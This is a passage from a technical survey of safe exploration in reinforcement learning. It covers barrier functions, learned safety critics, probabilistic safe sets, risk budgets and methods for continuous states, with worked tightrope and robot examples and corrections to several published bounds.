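which gives about 108 and so can't be right. The proof replaces the sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1M$ with $\ln(M+1)$, which is smaller than the sum, not larger. Using $1+\ln M$ instead gives a valid bound of about 155.

The agent needs finite time because it only has to detect that an action is unsafe, which is easier than estimating its risk. *Learning to be safe, in finite time*, a 2020 forerunner of this work, makes the same point.

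However, the agent can't tell when it has finished unless it knows a lower bound on the risk of unsafe actions, much as ASE needs $\tau$.

Castellano and colleagues also consider a designer who accepts actions with a risk of up to $\mu$. One harm is then not enough to condemn an action. The agent compares how likely its record would be if the risk were $\mu$ with how likely it would be if the risk were $\mu-\varepsilon$, and drops the action when the first is $1/\alpha$ times the second. With $\mu=0.1$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ at 0.05, an unsafe action lasts for up to about 179 tries on average. (The published formula gives 146, but it doesn't fully allow for how far the last harm can push the ratio past the threshold.)

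In a simulation of 1,000 actions, with risks drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2 and a limit of 0.1, raising $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$ reduced exposure but also made the agent drop more of the acceptable actions.

### Separating safety from reward with a barrier

When there are many states, an action can make harm unavoidable long before the damage signal appears. Castellano and colleagues record this danger in a *barrier function* $B$. Its correct value, $B^*(s,a)$, is 0 if some policy can avoid any chance of harm after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $-\infty$ if no policy can.

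Adding the barrier to a policy's ordinary value leaves the value unchanged if the policy is safe and makes it $-\infty$ if the policy has any chance of doing harm. The barrier works as an infinite penalty, but the agent stores it separately and never has to average it with ordinary rewards, so it can learn which actions are safe without knowing which ones earn high rewards.

The agent starts with $B=0$ for every pair. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, arriving in $s'$ and observing the damage signal $d$, it applies the update

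$$B(s,a)\leftarrow B(s,a)+\ln(1-d)+\max_{a'}B(s',a').$$

The method marks a state-action pair as unsafe if the step caused harm or if every action in the next state is already marked, and it never removes a mark. *Assured RL* (2020), an earlier version of the method, also gives a recursion for the probability of harm, but the barrier only needs to show whether that probability is zero.

An extension, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), allows up to $k$ units of damage in a run. It adds the remaining allowance to the state, so an action permitted early in a run may be forbidden after some damage.

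### Four falls on the tightrope

In the six-state tightrope example, the only harmful pair is the one at F, the ground. Suppose the walker starts each run on platform A and chooses at random among the unmarked actions. A run ends when she falls or after a fixed number of steps. Runs without a fall leave no marks. The runs with falls might go like this:

| Fall | What happens after she rushes and loses her balance | Pair marked |
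|---|---|---|
| 1 | She slides to the ground | F, only action |
| 2 | She slides to the ground | D, slide |
| 3 | She struggles until she reaches the ground | D, struggle |
| 4 | Both actions at D already have marks, and she falls | B, rush |

Rushing goes wrong one time in ten, so the walker needs 40 rushes on average to learn that it is unsafe. The eight unmarked pairs form the largest safe set. They include leap and sit because the method doesn't require a way back. Outside a simulation, a walker could strand herself on the ledge before learning anything about rushing.

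She needs so many falls because each update uses information from only one step ahead. If ten doomed states with one action each lay between a mistake and the visible harm, the agent would have to make the mistake 11 times before marking it. An agent that kept its records and reapplied the update to them after each run would need to make the mistake only once. On the tightrope, this would reduce the falls from four to two, since the walker would still have to find out where both actions at D lead.

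### How long it takes to find every unsafe pair

For their main theorem, Castellano and colleagues assume that the agent can sample any pair at any time, including pairs in doomed states. It samples uniformly among the unmarked pairs. They bound the expected number of samples until it has marked every unsafe pair by

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\ln(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $\rho$ is a lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities, like $\tau$ in ASE, but the agent doesn't need to know it. The *lag* $L$ measures how long the visible harm can be delayed. It is the number of layers of doomed states, starting with those where every action can do harm at once, then those where every action can lead to the first layer, and so on. (The proof relies on the same faulty inequality as before, and replacing the logarithm with $1+\ln(|S||A|)$ is again enough to correct it.)

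The tightrope has a lag of 2, because F forms the first layer and D the second. With twelve pairs and $\rho=0.1$, the published formula gives about 920 samples, while the exact average is 126. The walker takes 90 of these samples after marking everything at D, while she waits for a sampled rush to go wrong. About 19 of the 126 are samples of unsafe pairs, and only one of those does harm, because she can examine a slide without falling.

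Castellano and colleagues point out that finding the unsafe pairs can take far fewer samples than finding a nearly optimal policy. With $\rho=0.1$, a lag of 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a permitted loss of 0.1, their comparison gives 30 samples per pair for the first task and 100,000 for the second, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But this advantage depends on harm being reasonably common. If $\rho$ were one in a million, finding the unsafe pairs could take 3 million samples per pair.

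They tested the method on a simulated robot that moved at constant speed around a 5-by-5 square with an obstacle in the middle. Hitting the obstacle or a wall counted as damage. They divided the robot's positions into a 21-by-21 grid and used eight headings and eight actions, which gives 28,224 state-action pairs. The robot learned the barrier in 2 million episodes, each starting in a random state and lasting up to 100 steps.

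The robot then had to drive to a goal on the other side of the square, choosing only unmarked actions. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. A standard learner without the barrier reached it in 49 of 100, whether trained for 20,000 episodes or 50,000. When both succeeded, the robot with the barrier usually took fewer steps, although it kept further from the obstacle.

This shows that a finished barrier is useful, but not that the whole method learns faster. Learning the barrier had already taken the robot 40 times as many episodes as the standard learner's entire training, and the comparison leaves out the robot's crashes in those episodes.

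### What a known reward would save

An agent that knows the rewards can mark every immediately dangerous state-action pair before it starts. In the one-state case, this removes all exposure to harm if harm is a fixed property of each action. In larger problems, it also prevents harm in any state that offers both a dangerous action and a safe one.

The agent still has to learn which other actions lead to the pairs it has marked. If the tightrope walker knows that F is harmful, she needs three falls instead of four, because she must still discover where slide, struggle and rush lead. If she reapplies the update to old records, she falls twice whether or not she knows the rewards.

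Knowing the rewards may be more useful for deciding which dangers the agent can ignore. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) starts with a controller that already has preferred actions. It proves that, from any state where safety is still possible, a learner only has to exclude the unsafe actions that the controller prefers to the best safe one. If rushing earned nothing and the walker preferred to walk, she would never need to learn that rushing was dangerous.

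In their test on a simple simulated vehicle with deterministic dynamics, the learner took 196 samples over 20 episodes and failed four times, the last time in episode 15. Its estimate of the safe set was 43% too small, but its actions differed from the best safe ones by an average of only 2% of the available range. With a controller that chose actions at random, every unsafe action mattered, and the learner had to recover nearly the whole safe set.

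### How this compares with certification

Barrier learning needs no initial safe set, analogies or known $\tau$, so it can discover useful regions that ASE would never enter because it has no similar actions to practise. But the agent must accept the harm that ASE avoids by using prior knowledge.

If training stops early, ASE's certified set is still safe, but a barrier learner may have left some unsafe pairs unmarked, since it usually finds the rarest dangers last. A designer who knew a lower bound on the transition probabilities could calculate how much training would give a chosen probability of finding every unsafe pair, but knowing such a bound is one of the assumptions the method otherwise avoids.

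### Learned safety critics

A robot with continuous sensor readings has too many states for a table of marks. Researchers instead train a *safety critic*, usually a neural network that estimates how dangerous an action is in a given state. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, use

$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+(1-I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $I(s)$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. The result is a probability of failure that gives less weight to later failures. They first train the critic where failures are tolerable. On a new task, the agent then rejects actions whose estimated risk is above a limit.

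In simulations of navigation, four-legged walking and object handling with a five-fingered hand, this approach led to substantially fewer accidents on the new tasks than standard methods did. In records from early, clumsy runs, even careful actions look dangerous because careless ones follow them, so Srinivasan and colleagues trained the critic on runs in which the agent was already obeying the critic's current limit.

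However, a critic can fail to prevent harm when its estimates are inaccurate. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a bound on the probability of failure throughout training, but its agents still failed when the permitted risk was set to zero, mainly because the network was inaccurate early on. Avoiding danger can also deprive the critic of the data it needs. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose safe training runs may never include grasping a bag, which leaves its critic with little basis for judging whether dragging the bag is safe.

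#### Removing the discount

Most critics discount future harm because this makes learning stable. Each exact update shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single set. *ShieldVLA* (2026) proves this for a critic that it applies to vision-language-action models, which control robots from images and written instructions. However, as with a discounted penalty, distant failures have little effect on the estimates.

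*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) removes the discount and labels each state-action pair as safe or unsafe. Without a discount, the equation for these labels can have several solutions. On the tightrope walker's ledge, for example, sitting leads only to more sitting, so the equation only requires the label for sitting to equal itself, and either label satisfies it.

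For deterministic dynamics, they prove that every solution except the one that labels everything unsafe identifies a set of states in which the agent can avoid failure forever, and which it can't reach from outside. A table that starts without marks can't end up labeling everything unsafe, because it adds marks only in response to harm, but a neural network can, because training it on one pair also changes its estimates for others. They therefore include some examples known to be safe, which requires a little of the prior knowledge that the table didn't need.

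They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that had to avoid falling past the horizontal, and compared it with an earlier critic that used a discount factor of 0.9999. Over five training runs each, the new critic led to significantly fewer failures. After training, it was almost perfectly safe while still allowing a wide choice of actions. The earlier critic was completely safe only with strict thresholds that ruled out many more actions. The two learners also used different exploration rules, which may explain some of the difference in training failures.

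Discounting doesn't always change the learned safe set much. In a case study in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025), discounted and undiscounted critics learned safe sets with similar boundaries. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) describes a critic that has a single solution and, in theory, is exactly zero on the states from which a given policy stays safe. In practice, a smoothing approximation makes it slightly positive on those states, so the designer again has to choose a threshold.

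#### Critics that work alongside the task

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines reward and safety in one value. In each state the agent receives, besides its reward, a number that is negative if the state is a failure. A critic uses these numbers to estimate how safe the current policy is, and this estimate limits how much credit an action can get for future reward. In simulated control tasks, the trained agents had almost no safety violations. The safety guarantee applies only after learning has converged, so it doesn't protect the agent during training.

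Other recent critics need less information or predict fewer steps ahead. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) learns only from whether a run ended in failure, and improves survival in navigation and locomotion tasks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will fail within a limited number of steps. The critic reduced serious failures in tests that disturbed the robot or changed the terrain. But a critic with a limited horizon can miss a mistake whose consequences appear after that horizon.

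### When harm during training is acceptable

Letting an agent fail while it learns is acceptable where failures do little harm. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest training in simulation, with a slow-moving robot, with a person present, or from records of past accidents.

Simulators suit barrier learning well because the agent can start from any pair, as the theorem requires, and the simulator's probabilities don't have to be right. The barrier depends only on the support of each pair, so a designer can exaggerate rare dangers to save time. If a real rush fails once in 10,000 attempts, a simulator in which it fails once in ten reduces the average wait for a failure from 10,000 rushes to ten.

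The designer still has to know what can go wrong, though not how often. Simulating a failure that can't happen makes the agent too cautious, but leaving out a real one is dangerous. If the simulator for a robot vacuum cleaner has no slippery floors, the robot will never learn to keep back from the top of polished stairs.

Even a critic and a backup policy trained in advance may not be reliable enough. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025), an agent explored new behaviour and switched to a previously trained safety policy when it detected danger. With the best safety policy it made no mistakes in three training runs, but with the worst it made more than 25. In the cart-balancing task, every mistake happened after the safety policy had taken over, because the switch came too late. In a typical failure, the networks that estimated the danger gave sharply different estimates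 just beforehand, which suggests that the safety policy had little training in those situations.

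## Safe sets that allow a small probability of harm

Some agents have no completely safe actions. If a gust of wind or a slip could carry a robot into danger from any state, every state-action pair has some chance of leading to harm. ASE could then certify no pair as safe, and a barrier learner would eventually mark every pair as unsafe.

Suppose every action in the six-state tightrope example, even standing on platform A, carries a one-in-a-million chance of a gust that throws the walker to the ground, state F. The deletion procedure removes the action at F, then removes every other state-action pair because each can lead to F. The largest safe set is therefore empty, even though the walker could stand on the platform for 10,000 steps with a 99% chance of staying unharmed.

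The alternative is to choose a tolerance $\alpha$ and accept any state from which the agent can keep its risk within it. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, call the result the *maximal probabilistic safe set*:

$$S^*(\alpha)=\Big\{s:\ \inf_{\pi}\,P\big(\text{the agent ever reaches danger}\mid \pi,\ s_0=s\big)\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

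Roderick and colleagues' $\delta$ accounts only for errors in the agent's estimates, whereas an agent with a tolerance of $\alpha$ may cause harm even if it knows the dynamics perfectly.

A tolerance doesn't help if the run lasts forever and no state is completely safe. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* proves that, with finitely many states, the best chance of staying safe forever equals the best chance of reaching a state from which the agent can avoid danger with probability 1. From any other state, every policy has some chance of harm within a limited number of steps, so an agent that never leaves those states is eventually harmed. In the gusty version of the example, no state is completely safe, so the walker is certain to fall eventually. A positive tolerance is useful there only if the run ends after a fixed number of steps or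 at a safe final state. Huh and Yang assume that every run reaches such a state.

### Calculating the risk

Let $U(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of harm that the agent can achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. It is 1 if the pair has a negative reward, and otherwise

$$U(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\min_{a'}U(s',a').$$

The calculation starts with $U=0$ for every pair without a negative reward and applies the equation repeatedly. After each round, $U$ gives the lowest risk over a horizon one step longer than before. Starting from zero matters because, as with the undiscounted safety critic, the equation can have several solutions.

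Without the gusts, the eight pairs that the deletion procedure keeps have a risk of 0. The pairs at D and F have a risk of 1. Rush leads to C with probability 0.9 and to D with probability 0.1, so its risk is 0.1.

The size of each probability now matters, not just whether it is zero. If rush led to D once in a thousand attempts, its risk would be 0.001, and a tolerance of 0.01 would allow it. A tolerance also makes the result less sensitive to tiny probabilities. The deletion procedure removes walk if it has even a one-in-a-million chance of leading to D, even though the walker's risk of falling on the way to C would then be only about 1.25 in a million.

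An agent that doesn't know the probabilities can calculate the worst risk that its data allow:

$$\bar U(s,a)=\max_{\tilde T}\sum_{s'}\tilde T(s')\,\min_{a'}\bar U(s',a').$$

Here $\tilde T$ ranges over all next-state probabilities inside the confidence interval for the pair. To find the maximum, the agent moves as much probability as the interval allows from the least risky next states to the riskiest ones. ASE computes its goal policy with the same kind of interval, but chooses the probabilities that give the most reward.

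### Rushing and then resting

Suppose the walker has samples of 1,000 rushes, of which 100 ended in a fall and 900 took her to C, where she can rest. The observed risk is 0.1. Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 1000}}\approx 0.043.$$

The worst-case risk of rushing once and then resting is therefore about 0.143. A tolerance of 0.15 is enough to certify this plan, but 0.1 isn't.

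If one rush in ten kept failing, certifying the plan would take about 740 samples for a tolerance of 0.15 and about 18,400 for 0.11. No number of samples would be enough for a tolerance of exactly 0.1, because the upper limit would approach 0.1 but always stay above it. The Clopper–Pearson interval is tighter, but its upper limit after 1,000 samples is about 0.12, which is still too high for a tolerance of 0.1.

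This calculation assumes that resting is completely safe. If the walker had only a record of 1,000 rests without a fall, the same inequality would allow a risk of up to 0.043 per rest. The worst-case chance of a fall would be above 50% after 16 rests and would approach 1 over an endless run. She could rule this out if she knew a minimum transition probability, as in ASE. Tolerating some probability of harm therefore doesn't remove the need to find actions with no risk, unless the run has a limited length.

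### Keeping to a budget of risk

If the agent applied the limit $\alpha$ separately at every step, its risks could add up, as they do in Moldovan and Abbeel's method. Huh and Yang prevent this with a *Lyapunov function*, which works like a risk allowance that can shrink but cannot, on average, grow.

Their agent doesn't know the dynamics, but it can recognize danger once it gets there. It begins with a baseline policy and estimates two quantities for each state: the probability $V(s)$ that the current policy will lead to danger and the expected number of steps $H(s)$ until the run ends or reaches danger. The budget for each state is

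$$L(s)=V(s)+\varepsilon H(s),\qquad \varepsilon=\min_{s}\frac{\alpha-V(s)}{H(s)},$$

where the minimum covers the states whose current risk is within the tolerance. (Huh and Yang write $T$ for the number of steps.)

For example, let $\alpha$ be 0.2 and consider two states. Under the current policy, the first has a risk of 0.05 and an expected 10 steps remaining, and the second has a risk of 0.15 and an expected 20 steps remaining. The unused risk per step is 0.015 in the first state and 0.0025 in the second. The method uses the smaller figure everywhere, so the budgets are $0.05 + 10 \times 0.0025 = 0.075$ and $0.15 + 20 \times 0.0025 = 0.2$. A single state near the limit therefore makes the agent cautious in every other state, and if a state is exactly at the limit, no extra risk is allowed in any state.

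A new policy may replace the old one if, from every state, the expected budget after the next step is no larger than the current budget, counting a dangerous next state as 1. By induction, the new policy's risk can't exceed the budget in any state, so changing policies never removes a state from the set where the risk is within the tolerance $\alpha$. Among the permitted policies, the agent picks the one that looks safest.

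The proposition that states this result contains a slip. It requires only that the expected budget after one step be at most $\alpha$, which would let the agent take a new risk at every step. Suppose a state has a budget of 0.05, and an action leads to danger with probability 0.15 and otherwise back to the same state. The expected budget after one step is 0.1925, below the limit of $\alpha = 0.2$, but ten such actions cause harm about 80% of the time. The algorithm uses the correct condition.

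Huh and Yang use a second policy for exploration, because an agent that always acts as safely as possible learns little about the edge of its safe set. The exploration policy is the most dangerous one that the budget permits, according to the current estimates. In their illustration, an agent is at the edge of three known safe states, next to two states it has never visited. It treats the unvisited states as certain to be dangerous, so it steps towards them with probability $\alpha$ and turns back otherwise. If it returns safely to the known states often enough, it adds the new states to the safe set.

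The tolerance $\alpha$ applies to each episode of learning, not to learning as a whole. Huh and Yang set it to 0.2 in their experiments, so the agent could fail in 20 of every 100 episodes and still satisfy the requirement.

In the first experiment, the agent controlled the acceleration of an object on a line, and random disturbances often changed that acceleration. The object had to reach the middle without going too far or too fast. After 100 million steps, the method with the exploration policy had identified 44% of the true safe set on average, compared with 34% for ordinary learning. None of the learners exceeded the permitted failure rate, but the time limit on episodes also reduced their opportunities to fail.

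The second experiment used neural networks to control a simulated arm with two joints. The new method wrongly classified 4.1% of the state space as safe, against 7.3% for ordinary learning. In the best of ten runs, it identified 77.7% of the true safe set, but results varied widely between runs. The theorem assumes error-free estimates, and the budget gives no protection in states that the agent wrongly considers safe. Huh and Yang acknowledge that the guarantees can't hold strictly in practice.

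### Safety as an average reward

If the dynamics are known, a standard planning method can calculate the risk directly, so the agent doesn't have to learn a budget. *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs* assumes that the designer knows the equations of motion and the probability distribution of the noise, and its method involves no exploration or learning.

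The method changes the decision process so that an agent that enters danger stays there forever. Each step in an acceptable state earns a reward of 1, and each step in danger earns 0. Over an endless run, the average reward is 1 if the agent never enters danger and 0 if it ever does. The expected average reward is therefore the probability of staying safe forever. A single linear program calculates the highest such probability for every state, and the designer can then read off the safe set for any tolerated probability of harm.

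The paper tests the method on an object moving along a line and on an inverted pendulum, dividing their states into grids of about 26,000 and 40,000 points. The completely safe set isn't empty in either case, because the controller is strong enough to counteract the largest possible disturbance. Tolerating more risk enlarges the moving object's safe set only slightly. The pendulum's safe set nearly doubles, but only when the required probability of safety falls towards 40%, which few designers would accept.

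The program estimated its transition probabilities by simulating each state-action pair 100 times. An outcome with a 1% probability would be missed in more than a third of such sets of 100 simulations, so a pair that seemed completely safe might not be. The risk is small in these two tests because the simulation replaces every disturbance beyond the limit with the limit. The most extreme disturbance in each direction therefore has a probability of at least 16%, and 100 simulations are very likely to include it.

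### When the agent must also learn what is dangerous

Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, give the agent less information about danger. The agent knows its rewards but not the stochastic dynamics, and it can't tell from the rewards what is harmful. After each action it receives only a label, safe or unsafe, such as a human supervisor might give.

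Two assumptions make learning possible. The first is that the probability of a "safe" label depends on a score, a weighted sum of known features of the state and action whose weights the agent has to learn. The second is that the features change gradually, so that similar state-action pairs have similar scores.

The second assumption is that the agent has a cautious policy that limits how far the state can move in one step, regardless of the noise. For a car, this policy might be to drive slowly at a constant speed. The more an action differs from the cautious one, the further the state may move, and the designer also knows a bound on this movement.

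Before acting, the agent calculates a lower bound on its current score and subtracts the most the score could fall during the rest of the episode. It may take the action only if the result is above a threshold. Under the usual logistic formula, a threshold of 7 means a 99.91% chance of safety at each step. If the cautious policy can lower the score by at most 0.05 per step and 40 steps are left, the agent needs a score of at least 9 to behave cautiously throughout, and a higher score to take any bolder action.

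This calculation covers all the remaining steps of the episode, not just the next one. In the example, the agent has about a 96% chance of staying safe for all 40 steps, because $0.9991^{40}\approx 0.96$. The paper gives the permitted chance of harm as $1-(1-\mu)^{n}$, for a per-step safety of $\mu$ over $n$ steps. This must be a misprint for $1-\mu^{n}$, because its value here is almost 1, which would make the guarantee meaningless. The theorem accounts separately for the small chance that the estimated weights are wrong.

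Wachi and colleagues tested the method, called LoBiSaRL, in 100 randomly generated 20 by 20 grids. Moves went in the intended direction 80% of the time, and episodes lasted 50 steps.

| Method | Reward, relative to ignoring safety | Average number of unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.32 | 23.2 |
| Ignoring safety | 1.00 | 26.8 |
| Linear model of safety | 0.73 | 18.3 |
| Checking only the next action | 0.86 | 3.3 |
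| LoBiSaRL | 0.76 | 0.0 |

The most informative comparison is with the method that checks only the next action, because it shows what looking further ahead achieves. LoBiSaRL earned about a tenth less reward than that method but avoided the unsafe actions that method still took. However, the safety labels came from the same kind of model that the agent assumed, so the test doesn't show what happens when the score depends on something the features leave out. The worst-case drop in the score also grows with episode length, which makes the method hard to use for long runs.

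### Finding a small region that a policy rarely leaves

A designer who already has a policy may want to know which states to inspect for danger. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) look for the smallest set of states that the policy leaves with probability at most $\rho$ during a run of fixed length. They call this set a *safe zone*, but its definition doesn't involve harm, so if a policy always drives a robot down the stairs, its safe zone includes the foot of the stairs. If an engineer checks every state in the zone and finds no danger, the chance of harm in a run is at most $\rho$.

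Finding the smallest zone is NP-hard, even if the transition probabilities are known and a run has only two steps. The proof uses a random walk on a network where every point has the same number of neighbours. Among all groups of $k$ points, the walk is most likely to stay inside one where every point is connected to every other. Finding such a group is known to be NP-hard.

Choosing the most frequently visited states can leave gaps in the zone. A run counts as leaving the zone if even one of its states is missing, so a zone that omits a single necessary state may contain no complete run. In one test with 60 states, this method chose disconnected pieces and covered none of the runs.

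Cohen and colleagues build the zone from complete runs instead:

1. Sample a run of the policy.
2. If it contains $n$ states that aren't in the zone yet, add all of them with probability $1/n$, and otherwise discard the run.
3. After each addition, estimate how often the policy leaves the zone, and stop when the estimate is at most $2\rho$ plus a small margin.

A run with 20 new states thus has a 1 in 20 chance of being added, so on average it contributes one state, the same as a run with one new state. At most a fraction $\rho$ of all runs leave the best possible zone. So while the policy leaves the current zone with probability above $2\rho$, more than half of the runs with new states stay entirely inside the best zone, and on average at least half of the added states belong to it. If the algorithm is repeated several times and the smallest zone is kept, that zone is at most slightly more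 than twice the optimal size, with at least 99% probability. The chance of leaving it is at most slightly more than $2\rho$.

The third step uses the same form of Hoeffding's inequality as the calculation for rushing, so 1,000 runs again give a margin of error of 0.043 at 95% confidence. In a 30-by-30 grid where the agent sometimes drifted downwards, about 250 of the 900 states were enough to contain more than 80% of runs.

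The algorithm can't make exploration safe by itself, since it learns about the policy by running it thousands of times. It is better suited to checking a policy in a simulator or analysing records of past use. The result also applies only to that policy. If the agent later changes its behaviour, it may spend most of its time outside the inspected region.

### Continuous states: smoothness instead of analogies

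A drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so the agent can't list every state an action might lead to. It will almost never reach exactly the same state twice, which makes counting visits useless. Each single next state also typically has probability zero, so there is no positive minimum transition probability.

Methods for continuous systems therefore assume that the dynamics are smooth, as Bıyık and colleagues did for deterministic systems, and the designer gives a bound on how irregular the dynamics can be. This bound serves the same purpose as the analogies in ASE, but the designer doesn't have to specify which pairs are alike. The disadvantage is that one bound must cover the whole system, including places where the behaviour changes suddenly, such as the boundary between concrete and ice.

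#### Bounded noise

Prajapat and colleagues model the next state as $f(x,u)+\eta$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the control, $f$ is an unknown function and $\eta$ is noise. They assume known bounds on the size of the noise and on the kernel norm of $f$, which measures how irregular $f$ is. Their *confidence set* contains all functions that stay within the margins of error of a Gaussian process fitted to the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this set contains the true dynamics throughout the run.

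The limit on the noise rules out outcomes in place of $\tau$, but it excludes those too far from the predicted outcome instead of those that are too rare. The agent treats every disturbance within the limit as possible, however unlikely, so it tolerates no additional risk from noise. Only errors in the model count towards $\delta$.

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is 1.2 metres from the top of the stairs and is given a command that should move it 1.1 metres towards them. Its model may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres, and noise may add or subtract up to another 0.05 metres. The robot could then stop anywhere between 0.95 and 1.25 metres ahead, so it might fall. More data could reduce the model's error to 0.02 metres but wouldn't reduce the noise. The range would then be 1.03 to 1.17 metres, and the command would be safe.

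Prajapat and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole plans using two sets of policies. A policy belongs to the *pessimistic* set if it obeys the limits and ends in a known safe set for every function in the confidence set and every permitted disturbance. It belongs to the *optimistic* set if it does so with some margin for at least one of those functions. The robot's first command fails the pessimistic test but could pass the optimistic one, because a model in which it travels only 1 metre is still possible. As the agent learns, the pessimistic set grows and the optimistic set shrinks.

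The agent only executes pessimistic policies, but it chooses ones that would visit an uncertain state under at least one plausible model. It may not get there, because it doesn't know the dynamics. If it does, it learns about that state. If it ends up far from its planned path, the model must have been inaccurate somewhere along the way, and the agent learns from that error instead.

However, small errors can grow quickly over a long plan. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two nearby states. If the model is wrong by the same small amount at every step, the worst-case error after 50 steps is about 10 times that amount when $L=0.9$, but about 1,160 times when $L=1.1$. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short plans or for systems in which errors tend to shrink.

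To collect reward efficiently, Prajapat and colleagues' algorithm, SageDynX, compares the best reward that any optimistic policy could earn with a lower limit on what the best pessimistic policy will earn. It stops exploring once the two are close enough, even if much of the dynamics is still uncertain. They prove that this happens after a finite number of updates. Larger disturbances leave a larger gap, so they can guarantee less accuracy when there is more noise.

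In simulation, SageDynX controlled a drone with six state variables, which had to follow a heart-shaped path, and a racing car with four. Over ten runs of each task, its total shortfall relative to an agent that knew the dynamics was about a tenth as large as that of two alternatives. One of these didn't learn at all, and the other explored for 500 or 1,000 steps before trying to follow the path. Calculating each plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time control. The shortfall measures how efficiently the agent learns, while the safety claim rests on the assumptions about smoothness and noise and on the assumption of a safe set where the agent already knows the dynamics accurately.

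Prajapat and colleagues note that planning for the largest possible disturbance may be too cautious. They suggest using a probabilistic limit on the disturbance instead, which would again allow a small probability of harm.

#### Unbounded noise

Brogat-Motte and colleagues model the noise as Brownian motion, which can in principle push the system any distance, so they can't assume the noise is bounded. They accept a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ of being outside the safe region at any given moment, which is a weaker guarantee than a limit on the risk over a whole run.

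The paper's agent chooses a control plan, described by a few numbers, and runs it many times from the same initial conditions. From these runs, it estimates the probability distribution of the system's state at a chosen time, without estimating the equations of motion. This distribution gives the probability that the system is in the safe region. A regression then extends these estimates to similar plans and times. This works if the probability distribution changes smoothly, which the paper states as a condition on the distribution's derivatives called *Sobolev regularity*.

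The agent tries a new plan only if the estimated chance of safety, minus a margin of error, is at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every moment. The plan must also be likely to end in a region from which the system can restart, since the method depends on repeated runs. Among the plans that pass both tests, the agent picks the one it is most uncertain about. It must start with at least one plan known to be safe.

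The theorem guarantees that all the chosen plans meet these requirements with high probability, and that the estimates are accurate for every plan in the certified set. It requires the number of simulated paths per plan to grow faster than the number of plans tried. In the experiment, the agent tried 1,000 plans and estimated the probabilities for each from 200 simulated paths. The paper gives no values for the theorem's constants, so it is unclear whether 200 paths are enough for the guarantee to apply.

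The simulated system moved around a square in which the noise was strongest near one point. Each plan consisted of two directions of travel followed by a return towards the start. Brogat-Motte and colleagues then measured how well the agent could predict the safety of 1,000 plans:

| Permitted chance of being unsafe | Mean squared error of predicted safety |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.701 |
| 0.3 | 0.522 |
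| 0.5 | 0.374 |
| no limit | 0.002 |

An error of 0.701 is very large for a probability, since it corresponds to a typical mistake of about 0.84. The error is probably this large because the cautious agent stayed close to its first safe plan and had no data about most of the others. The regression predicts a value near zero where it has no data, so it would classify many safe plans as dangerous. These mistakes cause no harm, but they mean the agent learned to recognize only a small part of what it could safely do.
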